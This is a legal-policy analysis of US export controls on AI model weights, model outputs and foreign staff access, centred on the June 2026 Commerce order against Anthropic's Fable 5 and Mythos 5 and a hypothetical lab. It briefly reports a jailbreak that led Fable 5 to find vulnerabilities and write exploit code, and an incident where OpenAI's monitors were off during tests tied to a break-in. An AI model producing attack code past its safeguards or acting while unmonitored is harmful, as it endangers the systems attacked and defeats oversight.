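The rule that finally removed entry 4E091 in November 2026 is about computing power. In its summary, BIS describes new controls on foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies, on chips going to five countries where it fears diversion, and on chip factories, but none on weights. Morrison Foerster lists two parts of the Diffusion Rule that BIS kept, a licence exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of a rule on foreign-made chips, but names no successor to 4E091. So BIS appears to have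 dropped the control on weights without replacing it. The June 2026 order against Anthropic was narrower, restricting access to two of the company's models.

Removing 4E091 also reopened an older question about how the law classifies weights. They look more like object code, which the deemed export rule doesn't cover, than like source code, and BIS described AI models as software programs in the Diffusion Rule itself. But it put their weights in the technology group, which settled the question while 4E091 existed. A lab could now argue that copying weights to a foreign colleague's machine in the United States is not a deemed export. Even if it is, weights without a control number would probably be EAR99 and seldom need a licence. So Larkmoor probably needs no licence today for its Indian researcher to copy the weights, unless an end-use rule applies.

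### Answers as controlled technology

The Indian researcher also prompts the helpful-only version during a biology test and grades its replies. 4E091 would not have covered this. But *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, an article in the online law and national security journal Just Security, argues that existing law already applies to some of a model's answers. The EAR define technology by what the information is for, and the ITAR define technical data similarly. Neither definition depends on who or what produced the information. A working design for a missile's guidance system would be just as dangerous whether it came from a chatbot or a leaked document.

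The Law Reform Institute tested whether public models could produce technical data controlled under the State Department's weapons rules. It worked with an expert who used to help the department decide which items those rules cover. They asked models from four leading US developers plain questions, without any tricks to get past safeguards. Every model produced information that would likely count as controlled technical data in at least one category of weaponry. The institute has kept the categories secret to avoid helping anyone repeat the exercise.

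The institute called the tests a proof of concept and didn't build anything to check whether the answers were right. Accuracy matters legally as well as practically, because a design with a fatal mistake may not qualify as "technology" under export rules. The tests are good evidence that models can write text that an expert would take for controlled data, but weaker evidence that they can give an adversary a working weapon.

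Models learn largely from public text, and the EAR exclude published information. Just Security accepts that this exclusion will cover many model answers. But a model can combine scattered facts into instructions that nobody has published, or reason beyond those facts. A reply also does not count as published just because anyone could have asked for it, since the model wrote it for one person. The case for treating a reply as unpublished is strongest when the model solves a problem that the literature leaves open, and weaker when it summarizes a textbook, where every useful step is already in print.

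Some existing entries would cover work that labs ask models to do. If Larkmoor's model designed a sufficiently powerful AI chip, the plans could fall under 3E001, which covers technology for making such chips. Entry 4E001 covers technology for developing "intrusion software", which roughly means programs that get past a computer's defences. A model could produce such technology in a cyber test by explaining how to build a new attack. The entry exempts vulnerability disclosure and the response to cyber incidents, so giving details of a flaw to the browser maker who has to fix it may be allowed. Asking the model for attacks only to measure how good it is at hacking is harder to fit into either exemption. A licence exception can cover many exports of this technology, but it has conditions and excludes a few countries.

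In the researcher's biology test, the EAR does not cover an answer that repeats published work. If the model works out an unpublished step in making something on the control list and the researcher reads it, Larkmoor may have made a deemed export to India. Merely having the login would not be enough. If a program graded the replies and he saw only the scores, he would probably have received no technology.

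### Nobody can classify an answer in advance

A company should get its licence before it shares controlled technology, but a model's answer doesn't exist until someone asks for it. Just Security notes that experts may need hours to decide whether a piece of technical information is controlled, because they have to compare its details with the regulations, check whether it is already public and find out who will receive it. A chatbot replies in seconds, often to a user who can lie about where they are. Refusing every question that touches a controlled field would make models useless for much ordinary engineering and research. Filters help, but people get around them. Civil liability for an export violation can be strict, so a company may be liable even if a user tricked its model.

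This problem is smaller inside a lab, because Larkmoor knows its researcher's citizenship and chooses the questions in a formal test. It could assign only US citizens and permanent residents to the topics most likely to produce controlled answers, or apply for a licence to cover a particular field. Just Security recommends the access plans, with logs and staff screening, that universities and defence companies already use.

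Developers often test a new model because they don't know what it will say. A developer might ask about dangerous virology to find out whether the model can help, and if it can, the researcher will already have read the answer. The model's answers are even harder to predict in ordinary work, where an engineer who wants help with a cooling system could receive controlled details without asking for them. Larkmoor can discover such a release from its logs afterwards, but it can't undo it.

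It is unclear how much weight a lab should give the theory. According to Just Security, neither BIS nor the State Department had issued authoritative guidance on it. Its reading of the definitions is sound, and a lab would be rash to ignore it when testing a model for weapons or hacking skills. But it would be a poor basis for controlling an unreleased model as a whole, because the law could apply to one answer and not to the next.

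### Training code and methods

A researcher who has read the training code can remember much of it when he leaves, so it is the kind of knowledge the deemed export rule was meant to control. 4E091 applied only to the numbers that training produces, so it did not cover the training code.

BIS did not require a licence to share methods, reasoning that a rival who knew them would still need thousands of advanced chips. But it acknowledged that secret improvements in method let closed developers get more ability from the same amount of computing. AGORA's copy of the rule shows that its security conditions for data centres put "proprietary techniques used for advanced AI training" in the same top security category as the weights, so officials evidently thought the techniques were worth stealing.

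The older entries concern the machines used for training. Entry 4D090 covers software specially designed for developing or producing advanced AI computers, and 4E001 covers much of the technology for the same work. A lab that designs its own chips or servers may have a lot of material covered by these entries and by 3E001. Code that trains a language model is different because it uses a computer instead of helping to design one. 4E001 also covers technology for using many of the listed computers, but it expressly excludes use of the AI computers in entry 4A090. For other computers, a training script would rarely meet BIS's narrow, six-part definition of "use".

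The controls on hacking tools come closer to covering a model. Entry 4A005 covers systems specially designed or modified to generate, control or deliver intrusion software, and 4D001 covers software specially designed for developing or producing those systems. A general-purpose model that happens to be good at hacking would be hard to describe as specially designed for it. But if Larkmoor wrote code to turn its model into an automated attacker for a security test, and the finished system fell under 4A005, showing that source code to the Indian researcher could be a deemed export.

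He probably would not need a licence to read the rest of the training code or to study the order in which Larkmoor feeds data to its model, the settings it uses and the experiments that failed, because none of this obviously matches an entry on the list. If he took a job in Bangalore the following year and described it all to his new colleagues, he would be exporting unpublished technology to India, but he probably would not need a licence for that either. Larkmoor would have to rely on its employment contract and trade secret law.

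## The June 2026 order that barred Anthropic's foreign staff from its own models

The Commerce Department can restrict an AI model without using its control list. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter that required a licence before the company gave Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 to any foreign person anywhere. The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick withdrew it 18 days later.

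According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had released both models on 9 June, before the order, with Fable 5 going to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of cybersecurity partners. But the power Lutnick used doesn't depend on a release, and he applied it to people inside Anthropic. He could have sent much the same letter about a model that had never been shown to anyone outside the company.

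### Eighteen days in June

The dispute began when researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, reported a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities for them and, in one case, also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser whose account appears in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the Trump administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused.

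Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on a Friday and took effect at once. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reported that he threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the order as a ban on all access by foreign nationals. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including American customers.

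Two weeks of almost daily talks followed. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic could now give Mythos 5 without a licence to the organisations named in an annex, to their foreign employees and to its own. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* quotes the passage, and Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) puts the number of approved US institutions at more than 100. The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place, so for four days Anthropic's foreign staff needed a licence to use Fable 5 but not Mythos 5, even though Mythos 5 was the version with fewer safeguards.

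Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, including those on deemed exports, and Anthropic restored access the next day. According to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026), Anthropic had promised in return to look for security risks and report them, tell the government about malicious use of either model, and work with officials on how to release current and future models. Commerce kept the right to bring the licence requirement back if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed.

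Anthropic also offered to let officials test future models before broad release, if those models substantially advanced abilities relevant to national security. That offer might not cover a model the company never planned to release.

### How an is-informed letter works

Lutnick's first letter was an "is-informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell one company that it now needs a licence for specified exports. BIS doesn't have to publish these letters or ask for public comments first. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, BIS has sent them fairly regularly to stop American companies from supplying chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, and has often followed them with public restrictions. The Anthropic letter was unusual because it covered all foreign people instead of a few suspect buyers.

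A company that receives a letter can apply for a licence or stop the exports. Anthropic would have had to apply through BIS's online portal and mention the letter. HealSecurity's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* explains that the licence requirement would last until BIS sent another letter to change or cancel it.

BIS can act quickly partly because the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review applications for export licences, don't have to sign off on an is-informed letter. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the Anthropic letter had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to. He said the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When a member of Congress asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said this was the job of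 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of Commerce.

BIS can write such a letter about any item subject to the EAR, whether or not it has a control number. That makes these letters well suited to unreleased models. Larkmoor's model is in the United States and Larkmoor has published nothing about it, so BIS could restrict it the week training ended.

But BIS would first have to know about the model. In June the warning came from Amazon's researchers, who could test Fable 5 because Anthropic had released it. Outside Larkmoor, only the evaluator it invited in could give a similar warning about its model.

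### The two powers that Lutnick cited

According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick relied on one regulation and one statute. The regulation, 15 CFR 744.22, is part of the EAR. Paragraph (b) lets BIS require a licence for specific exports when it finds an unacceptable risk of "military-intelligence" use. The item might go directly to a military-intelligence user in certain countries, including China and Russia, or somebody else might divert it to one.

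Lutnick cited 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind the EAR. This provision authorises interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

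The regulation comes with a fast procedure but is about particular countries, while the statute looks broader but may require Commerce to use a slower procedure. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"* (2026) reproduces a letter to Lutnick in which four House members, two from each party, asked whether Commerce had completed the interagency and public notice process. They read section 4817(b)(2) as requiring that process before Commerce can identify an emerging technology. Kessler's later testimony suggests that Commerce hadn't completed the interagency part. If so, the government would have to argue either that interim controls are exempt from the process or that the regulation was enough on its own.

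### Whether a model is technology

The order could stop a foreign employee from using Mythos 5 only if the model counted as technology, giving the employee access counted as releasing it, and the danger justified covering foreigners from every country.

The Export Control Reform Act defines technology as information "necessary" to develop, produce or use an item, while the EAR use the word "required". Mayer Brown points out that Lutnick never identified the item for which Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were necessary. The government could have named hacking tools, which Mythos 5 can help write, but people also write them without it. The EAR's definition of technology does include the word "models", but the word has been there since at least 1996, so it can't have been meant to cover anything like Claude.

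The government's case is stronger if "the model" means the weights. Rozenshtein calls them the cleanest fit for export controls, and BIS had classed weights as technology in entry 4E091, which was still in the regulations in June 2026. The main counterargument is that weights resemble object code, which the deemed export rule excludes.

Whether the weights are classified as technology matters mainly for staff inside the United States, since sending the weights to London is an export either way. When BIS deleted 4E091 in November 2026, the government lost some of its best evidence for that classification.

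Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that the EAR might not have applied to Anthropic at all, because they exclude widely disseminated software. That argument seems weak, since hundreds of millions of people could use Fable 5 but none of them could download it or pass it on. It is even weaker for an unreleased model.

### Whether access is a release

Commerce seems to have treated access and export as the same thing. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote that safeguards were now good enough for trusted partners "to access" Mythos 5, and concluded that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export it to them.

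Harvard Law Review notes that someone who prompts Fable 5 never sees its weights, architecture or source code, and considers it a stretch to call this a release of the model's technology. BIS's 2016 view that potential access is not a release supports that reading. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes the underlying difficulty as one of possession. A foreign customer uses a capability while the technology stays in the United States, but export law was written for things that move.

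BIS had also published three advisory opinions on cloud computing, which Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) explains. In 2009, BIS said that a company renting out computing power is not the exporter when a customer uses that power to create technology and download it. In 2011, it concluded that a cloud provider therefore needs no deemed export licences for foreign IT staff who can access customers' controlled data. In 2014, it said that letting people use software online does not count as exporting it, as long as they don't download it.

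The 2014 opinion is the most damaging to the government's case. If a customer can run a program on somebody else's server without receiving an export of the program, it's hard to see why prompting Mythos 5 would be different. The 2011 opinion concerns foreign staff, but it would probably be little help to an AI lab such as Anthropic in sharing its own weights with them, because BIS was excusing a provider that stored other people's technology.

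Latham & Watkins warns that the opinions depend on the facts of each case and that BIS never intended them as a complete set of rules. BIS could also change its position. But according to Mayer Brown, companies had relied widely on the opinions, which were still on the BIS website in June.

Congress had been working to close the same gap. In January 2026, the House voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate foreign people's remote access to items subject to the EAR. The bill was in a Senate committee in March and still pending in June. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both infer from the bill that BIS didn't already have this power. The inference is reasonable, though legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power an agency already has, and the sponsors were mainly worried about Chinese companies renting advanced chips. One sponsor, Senator Dave McCormick,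 said BIS had no authority to require a licence for such rentals.

The bill could cover foreign staff in the United States too. It defines remote access as using a network to reach an item from "a location other than where the item is physically located", and doesn't require the person to be abroad. Larkmoor's visa-holding researcher is in San Francisco and the model runs in Oregon. If the bill became law and Commerce found that using the model could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy, BIS could write a rule requiring him to get a licence before prompting it.

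Commerce's best argument under existing law may be distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. A rival that asks enough questions can copy some of a model's abilities without getting the weights, as Anthropic has complained that DeepSeek and other foreign labs did. Access could therefore give away the technology gradually. Harvard Law Review replies that a skilled engineer can also work backwards from object code to source code, yet the deemed export rule doesn't cover object code. That is a good answer under current law. Distillation also takes a very large number of questions, so it's a better reason to limit bulk use than to require a licence for one employee's first prompt.

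Commerce could instead have treated certain answers as controlled technology, and Rozenshtein thinks the definition arguably covers answers that would help with cyberattacks. But Lutnick restricted two whole models without naming any kind of answer, and the answers he feared didn't exist yet. Mayer Brown thinks BIS's real concern may have been the models' offensive output, in which case an order limited to that output would have been easier to defend.

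Sanctions law is probably not a better tool, according to the Harvard Law Review. The Treasury already uses it to restrict some cloud services to Russia, but the sanctions statute bars controls on "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of an is-informed letter.

### Why every foreign person?

The military-intelligence regulation applies only to certain countries, but Lutnick's order applied to citizens of every foreign country. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS factual grounds to worry about foreign military intelligence. But the firm found no precedent for using that worry to require a licence for every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose.

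The government could reply that the regulation also covers diversion, and that China can get restricted technology through friendly countries. Semafor reported that US officials were concerned about Mythos partners with close links to China, apparently including a South Korean telecommunications company. That is a good reason to check particular partners, but a poor one to bar a British engineer at Anthropic while an American colleague keeps working, especially since the order didn't stop a US person from passing the model's answers to anyone, as noted by the R Street Institute, a think tank critical of the order.

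BIS had taken nearly the opposite approach in 4E091, which exempted the permanent regular employees of US companies from its worldwide licence requirement. Lutnick moved back towards that position on 26 June by exempting Anthropic's foreign employees. The exemption, as Axios and Semafor quote it, does not distinguish between nationalities.

### Staff with the weights and staff with a login

Commentators who doubt that access to a model counts as a release of technology make an exception for some employees. Harvard Law Review does not extend this doubt to Anthropic staff who work directly with the weights, since they probably do receive technology. Rozenshtein notes that a control on weights alone would not cover ordinary users, because the weights never leave Anthropic's servers, but would still affect foreign employees.

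The table shows how this difference between holding the model and receiving its answers would apply to Larkmoor if BIS had sent it a letter like Anthropic's.

| Act | What the person receives | Strength of the claim that this is an export |
|---|---|---|
| Larkmoor sends the weights to its British colleague in London | The model | Strong, because the weights leave the country |
| The Indian researcher copies the weights in San Francisco | The model | Fairly strong if weights are technology, but it fails if they count as object code |
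| The Indian researcher prompts the model in San Francisco | Answers | Weak, unless an answer reveals controlled technology |
| The British colleague prompts the model from London | Answers | Weak, for the same reason and because of the 2014 cloud opinion |
| A US citizen in San Francisco copies the weights or prompts the model | The model or answers | None |

Under the reading Anthropic followed in June, Larkmoor would need a licence for everything in the table except the last row. If a court accepted only the narrower argument about weights, Larkmoor could let its foreign staff keep prompting the model but would have to block their access to the machines and storage that hold the weights.

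Rozenshtein warns that even the narrower control could keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the faults that worried the government, and that over time American labs would struggle to hire the foreign scientists they depend on.

### The argument over the danger

Lutnick told Anthropic that officials feared its models could reach military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern. Sacks said the Amazon jailbreak, a method of getting past the safeguards, could make a "cyber weapon" operable. He also said that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety and that the government used export controls as a last resort.

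Anthropic thought the jailbreak was minor. It found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same exploit demonstration. It argued that if every developer had to withdraw models over such narrow flaws, new releases would essentially stop. Anthropic supported the government having the power to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in statute. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter backing the company. Anthropic still trained a new filter, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often.

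Anthropic's tests are good evidence that the Amazon report alone didn't justify shutting off Fable 5. They are less relevant to Mythos 5, which Anthropic says finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts.

The jailbreak also does little to explain the ban on foreign staff. It worried officials because it might give outsiders abilities that the safeguards were supposed to block. Some lab employees may use versions without those safeguards, so they have the abilities whether or not anyone finds a jailbreak. For an unreleased model, the government would need a different reason, such as what the model can do without safeguards.

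The R Street Institute argued that Anthropic could not comply with the deemed export part of the order, because a company can't use location to block a foreign engineer in its own office. This is a fair point about customers, but Anthropic knows who its employees are and can take away their access. A lab with an unreleased model could obey a similar order much more easily than Anthropic did, since it would have few or no outside users to check.

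Critics also suspected that the government had singled Anthropic out. The company was already fighting the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans to impose similar controls on comparable models. Officials did put pressure on OpenAI, which released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to only a short list of partners that the government had approved. OpenAI did this at the government's request, whereas Anthropic faced penalties.

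### Legion LegalTech and the next letter

Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to vacate the order and signalled that it would also seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). Legion argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, as MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reported. The company also argued that Fable 5 and its answers were informational materials.

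Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, according to its own lawyers in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The case therefore didn't settle whether access to a model is an export. It would have been an imperfect test for unreleased models, because Legion was a customer and never had the weights. A dispute over foreign staff who handle weights would be a stronger test, but an employee or a lab would have to bring it.

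BIS could put its theory into a public rule instead of another private letter. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use 0Y521, a holding category on the control list, to publish the technical thresholds that concern it, so that every developer would know them in advance. BIS doesn't appear to have done this in its November 2026 rule on remote access, which mainly covers computing power.

At the July hearing, Kessler said he expected the government to write more rules on the release of advanced models. For now, he pointed to the voluntary scheme in President Trump's executive order of 2 June, which lets developers show the government their models before release. Representative Ami Bera asked what would happen if the next lab didn't volunteer. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models.

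## Licences for foreign staff, and the limits on using nationality

A lab that gets a letter like Anthropic's can keep its foreign staff working on the model only if BIS licenses or exempts them. BIS licenses deemed exports one person at a time, but it has found several ways to exempt whole groups of employees.

### One application for one engineer

Each licence application to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can name only one foreign person, and BIS returns any that lists more, according to its *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons* (2024). If Larkmoor wanted ten Chinese citizens on work visas to help with its 4D001 source code, which is secret and used to design high-performance computers, it would have to file ten applications.

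Larkmoor uploads the engineer's passport, visa, work authorisation and CV, along with its technology control plan, which sets out who may access controlled technology and how the company keeps everyone else out. It also writes a letter of explanation giving the address where he will see the code, the form in which he will receive it, what he will do with it and what the company expects to gain. Larkmoor must identify the code by its control number, and BIS warns that "for research purposes" is too vague a description of its use. The company must also enter a dollar value on the application form, but $1 is enough.

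BIS requires the CV to include his place of birth, every foreign citizenship and permanent residency he holds, any military service with his rank and duties, and an explanation for any gap in his work or education. Larkmoor should also list any family or property he has in the United States. BIS looks only at his most recent citizenship or residency to decide whether Larkmoor needs a licence, but it considers his whole history when deciding whether to grant one. This is close to what the Deemed Export Advisory Committee wanted in 2007, except that BIS examines only people whose most recent citizenship or residency already means a licence is required.

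A licensing officer then checks that the control number fits the item, that the stated use is plausible and that the recipient isn't barred from getting it. BIS's enforcement staff can recommend for or against approval, the Defense, Energy and State departments can review the case, and a senior officer has to sign off. Scott (2024) lists these steps in *BIS' Export License Approval Process Reduces Risk of Threats*, an audit by the Commerce Department's inspector general. The other departments have 30 days to give a recommendation, according to the think tank CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, and if they disagree the case goes to an interagency committee.

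BIS's policy is to approve the application if it sees no unacceptable risk of diversion and the company accepts the conditions. The engineer has to certify in writing that he won't pass the code on without getting any permission he needs. Larkmoor has to report every year on his job and immigration status. If he leaves, it has to report where he went, if it knows. The licence is valid only while his visa and work authorisation are. The reports stop if he gets a green card, even though he may know the code very well by then.

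He can't see the code until BIS approves the application, because a company must have the licence before it releases the technology, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Controls on Additive Manufacturing, Quantum Computing*. Larkmoor can still employ him on work that needs no licence, such as published research. *New Guidance for Foreign Employee Export License Applications*, by the law firm Shipman & Goodwin, says that employers must also tell the immigration service about the licence requirement when they sponsor certain visas, including the H-1B. Larkmoor may therefore have to consider the licence before he arrives.

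Computer-design code is fairly easy to describe in a letter. An unreleased model would be harder to describe, because a licence covers only the technology described in the application and a lab may save new snapshots of the weights every few days. If BIS controlled the weights again, Larkmoor would want the licence to cover later versions too.

### Two months, on average

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) processed about 30,500 licence applications of all kinds in 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress, Fiscal Year 2025*. Applications took an average of 62 days, up from 60 in 2024. BIS says this is well within the 90-day statutory benchmark and that a 43-day government shutdown slowed its work. The report gives no separate figures for deemed exports, the nationalities of the people involved or refusals.

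The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress, Fiscal Year 2023* gives outcomes for all licences together. BIS processed 37,943 applications that year, in an average of 38 days. It approved 85%, returned 13% without a decision and refused 2%. If an application for a foreign engineer is returned, the engineer still can't see the code. The approval rate may be out of date, since BIS now accuses the previous administration of "rubber-stamping" applications.

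The averages probably understate how long many applicants wait, because they cover only applications that BIS has finished processing. Zheng (2026), in *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China*, reports a July survey by the US-China Business Council in which two-thirds of companies said they had licences pending for at least three months. About a third of respondents complained of delays to deemed export licences, and some described unjustified refusals and trouble recruiting foreigners. Only 31 companies responded, and the council lobbies for firms that want to sell to China, so the percentages are rough. But a July letter to BIS, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), supports the complaint about delays. It cited reports that BIS was holding routine applications indefinitely, and said that the Commerce Department's loss of about 20% of its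 staff had contributed to major delays.

Even the official average review time is long for an AI lab. Anthropic's staff had used Mythos Preview for only six weeks when the company announced it. If Anthropic had applied for a licence for a foreign engineer on the first day, an average review would have ended almost three weeks after the announcement.

### Exempting whole groups

The most generous alternative, the exception for encryption, lets American companies share most encryption items, including source code, for internal use with their foreign employees, contractors and interns, except nationals of a few countries such as Iran. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception ENC*, private companies based in certain friendly countries can also receive such items to develop new products, without a classification request or a report.

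If BIS treated model weights this way, almost all of Larkmoor's foreign staff could keep working without any paperwork. That makes sense for encryption, which companies need in ordinary products and which does little harm during development. It makes less sense for a model that can find new attacks or help with a pathogen as soon as training ends.

BIS went nearly as far with advanced chips in October 2022, when it restricted exports of technology for advanced computing and chipmaking to China but left deemed exports out of the new requirements. American chip companies could therefore show the technology to Chinese citizens in the United States without a licence. BIS and the other agencies had concluded that the benefit of access to foreign talent outweighed the risk, and they expected companies to guard their own secrets.

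The inspector general's office took no position on that decision, but Scott criticised what followed. BIS officials told the auditors they had no programme for assessing whether companies' internal controls worked. BIS replied that companies limited access, vetted employees and used non-disclosure agreements, and it eventually agreed to take further steps, starting with more outreach to companies. The same gap would be a serious weakness in a regulator of AI labs. OpenAI's monitors were off during the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in, and an agency that relied on the company's written policy would have had no way to know.

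In September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried an approach in between with its *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions*, which put new controls on quantum computers, 3D printing of metals and the newest generation of chips, which use gate-all-around transistors. For most of this technology, companies needed licences only for foreign staff from two groups of countries, which include China and Russia. The rule also let existing employees and contractors keep the access they already had.

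For quantum technology, even staff from those countries could get access under a general licence, a standing permission that nobody has to apply for. The employer had to report each year on the people it shared the technology with, giving roughly the information an individual application would contain, and tell BIS within 30 days when one of them left. BIS could then require an individual licence for anyone whose access worried it. BIS justified the general licence by noting that more than half of quantum-related degrees in the United States go to temporary residents, and said that requiring individual licences would be "devastating" to progress in the field.

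BIS was stricter about the new chip designs. Chinese and Russian engineers who already worked for a company could continue under a general licence with yearly reports, and the licence covered future versions of the same technology. The flowchart in Wilson Sonsini's *Deemed Export License Requirements and Reporting* (2024) shows that a company needed an individual licence for anyone from those countries hired after 6 September. BIS would probably refuse to grant one, since it presumes denial for exports of this technology to those countries.

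The same rule created an exception for countries that have adopted matching controls. If Britain and the United States both controlled model weights, a similar exception could let Larkmoor send the weights to its London office without an individual licence, but it would not cover the Chinese engineer in San Francisco.

The table shows what each design would mean if BIS applied it to the weights of Larkmoor's model.

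| Design | British engineer | Chinese engineer already on staff | Chinese engineer hired later |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 order | Individual licence | Individual licence | Individual licence |
| Partner-country exception | No licence, if Britain has matching controls | Individual licence | Individual licence |
| New chip designs, 2024 | No licence | General licence, yearly report | Individual licence, probably refused |
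| Quantum, 2024 | No licence | No licence | General licence, yearly report |
| Chip rule, 2022 | No licence | No licence | No licence |
| Encryption exception | No licence | No licence | No licence |

The quantum design looks like the best starting point for AI. Under it, the government learns who has access and can stop one person without stopping the rest. The stricter version for chips mainly sorts people by when they were hired, which is weak evidence of whether they are trustworthy, and it leaves in place the engineers who know most. But yearly reports would be too slow for AI. A lab could train a model, use it to build a successor and delete the original before BIS learned who had worked on it. Larkmoor would need to report each person before giving them access, or within days, and its reports would have to include the existing staff whom the quantum rule exempts.

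### Small fines for sharing with staff

In 2014, Intevac, a Californian equipment maker, agreed to pay $115,000 to settle a BIS case that partly concerned a Russian employee. The company had given him controlled technology, such as drawings and blueprints for parts, without a licence. When it realised it needed one, it applied, but it did not cut off his access while the application was pending.

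Ingersoll Machine Tools, an Illinois company, agreed in 2008 to pay $126,000 over releasing industrial machine technology to Indian and Italian citizens in the United States. Some technology needs a licence even when the recipient is a citizen of a close American ally such as Italy.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) punishes shipments of goods far more heavily than releases of technology to foreign employees. In February 2026, it announced a $252 million penalty against Applied Materials for sending chipmaking equipment to a company on its blacklist. One reason is that the law caps civil penalties at a fixed sum per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is larger, and a conversation at a whiteboard usually has no price. BIS also seems to bring few cases about foreign employees. Its report for 2025 gives a total of 53 administrative enforcement actions, and none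 of those it lists is described as a release to a foreign employee.

A fine the size of Intevac's would be negligible for a company like OpenAI or Anthropic. A criminal charge or an order denying the company the right to export would matter much more, and BIS can seek either.

### The risk of excluding too many people

A lab that restricts its most dangerous model to US citizens as a precaution could break the Immigration and Nationality Act. The act forbids most employers to discriminate by citizenship status when they hire or fire, unless another law, a regulation or a government contract requires it. It protects citizens, most green-card holders, refugees and asylees. Export law deliberately exempts the same groups from the deemed export rule, and BIS's definition of who is exempt cites the act. So an employer usually can't use the deemed export rule to justify turning away a refugee,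 because the rule treats refugees like citizens.

The Justice Department has settled with several companies that misapplied export rules in hiring. In 2019, Honda Aircraft agreed to pay $44,626 over job advertisements that restricted posts by citizenship, which the department traced to a misunderstanding of export rules. In 2023, General Motors agreed to pay $365,000. The department found that GM required permanent residents to show an unexpired foreign passport as a condition of employment, and that it combined its export check with its check of permission to work. Under the settlement, GM had to separate the two checks, stop demanding unnecessary documents, train its staff and accept monitoring by the department.

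Larkmoor would therefore be unwise to advertise a job on its model for "US citizens only", particularly now that BIS has taken weights off its list and no export rule clearly requires even a narrower restriction. It could limit the job to citizens, green-card holders, refugees and asylees with much less risk under this statute, which doesn't protect people on work visas from citizenship discrimination. But if it singled out Chinese or Iranian visa-holders when no law required it, they might have a claim for national-origin discrimination under the Civil Rights Act. That act also covers assignments and promotions, so Larkmoor couldn't avoid the problem by hiring them and then keeping them away from the model.

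An order like Lutnick's legally protects a lab only when it restricts people the order covers. Anthropic described the June order as a ban on "foreign nationals", which could be read to include green-card holders, but the order did not apply to them. A lab that dismissed its green-card holders to comply would therefore have exposed itself to a discrimination claim.

### What a passport says about risk

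Any rule based on nationality would affect a large part of the field. The research group MacroPolo studied researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, using the country of their first degree as a proxy for their country of origin. Among the top-tier researchers working at US institutions in 2019, 31% had earned that degree in the United States and 27% in China. By 2022, the figures were 37% and 38%. The National Foundation for American Policy found in 2023 that immigrants had founded or co-founded 28 of 43 leading American AI companies.

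These numbers overstate how many people a deemed export rule would cover, because many of the researchers have since become permanent residents or citizens. They also describe conference authors rather than AI lab staff, and they predate the current boom. But they are strong evidence that a lab that excluded foreigners would lose many of its best researchers.

Some of those people would probably take their experience to competitors abroad. The Carnegie Endowment traced 100 leading Chinese researchers who had been at US institutions in 2019 and found in 2025 that 87 were still at one. But this is weak evidence that they would stay if BIS kept them out of the most interesting work, because the main American chip controls of those years exempted Chinese staff in the United States.

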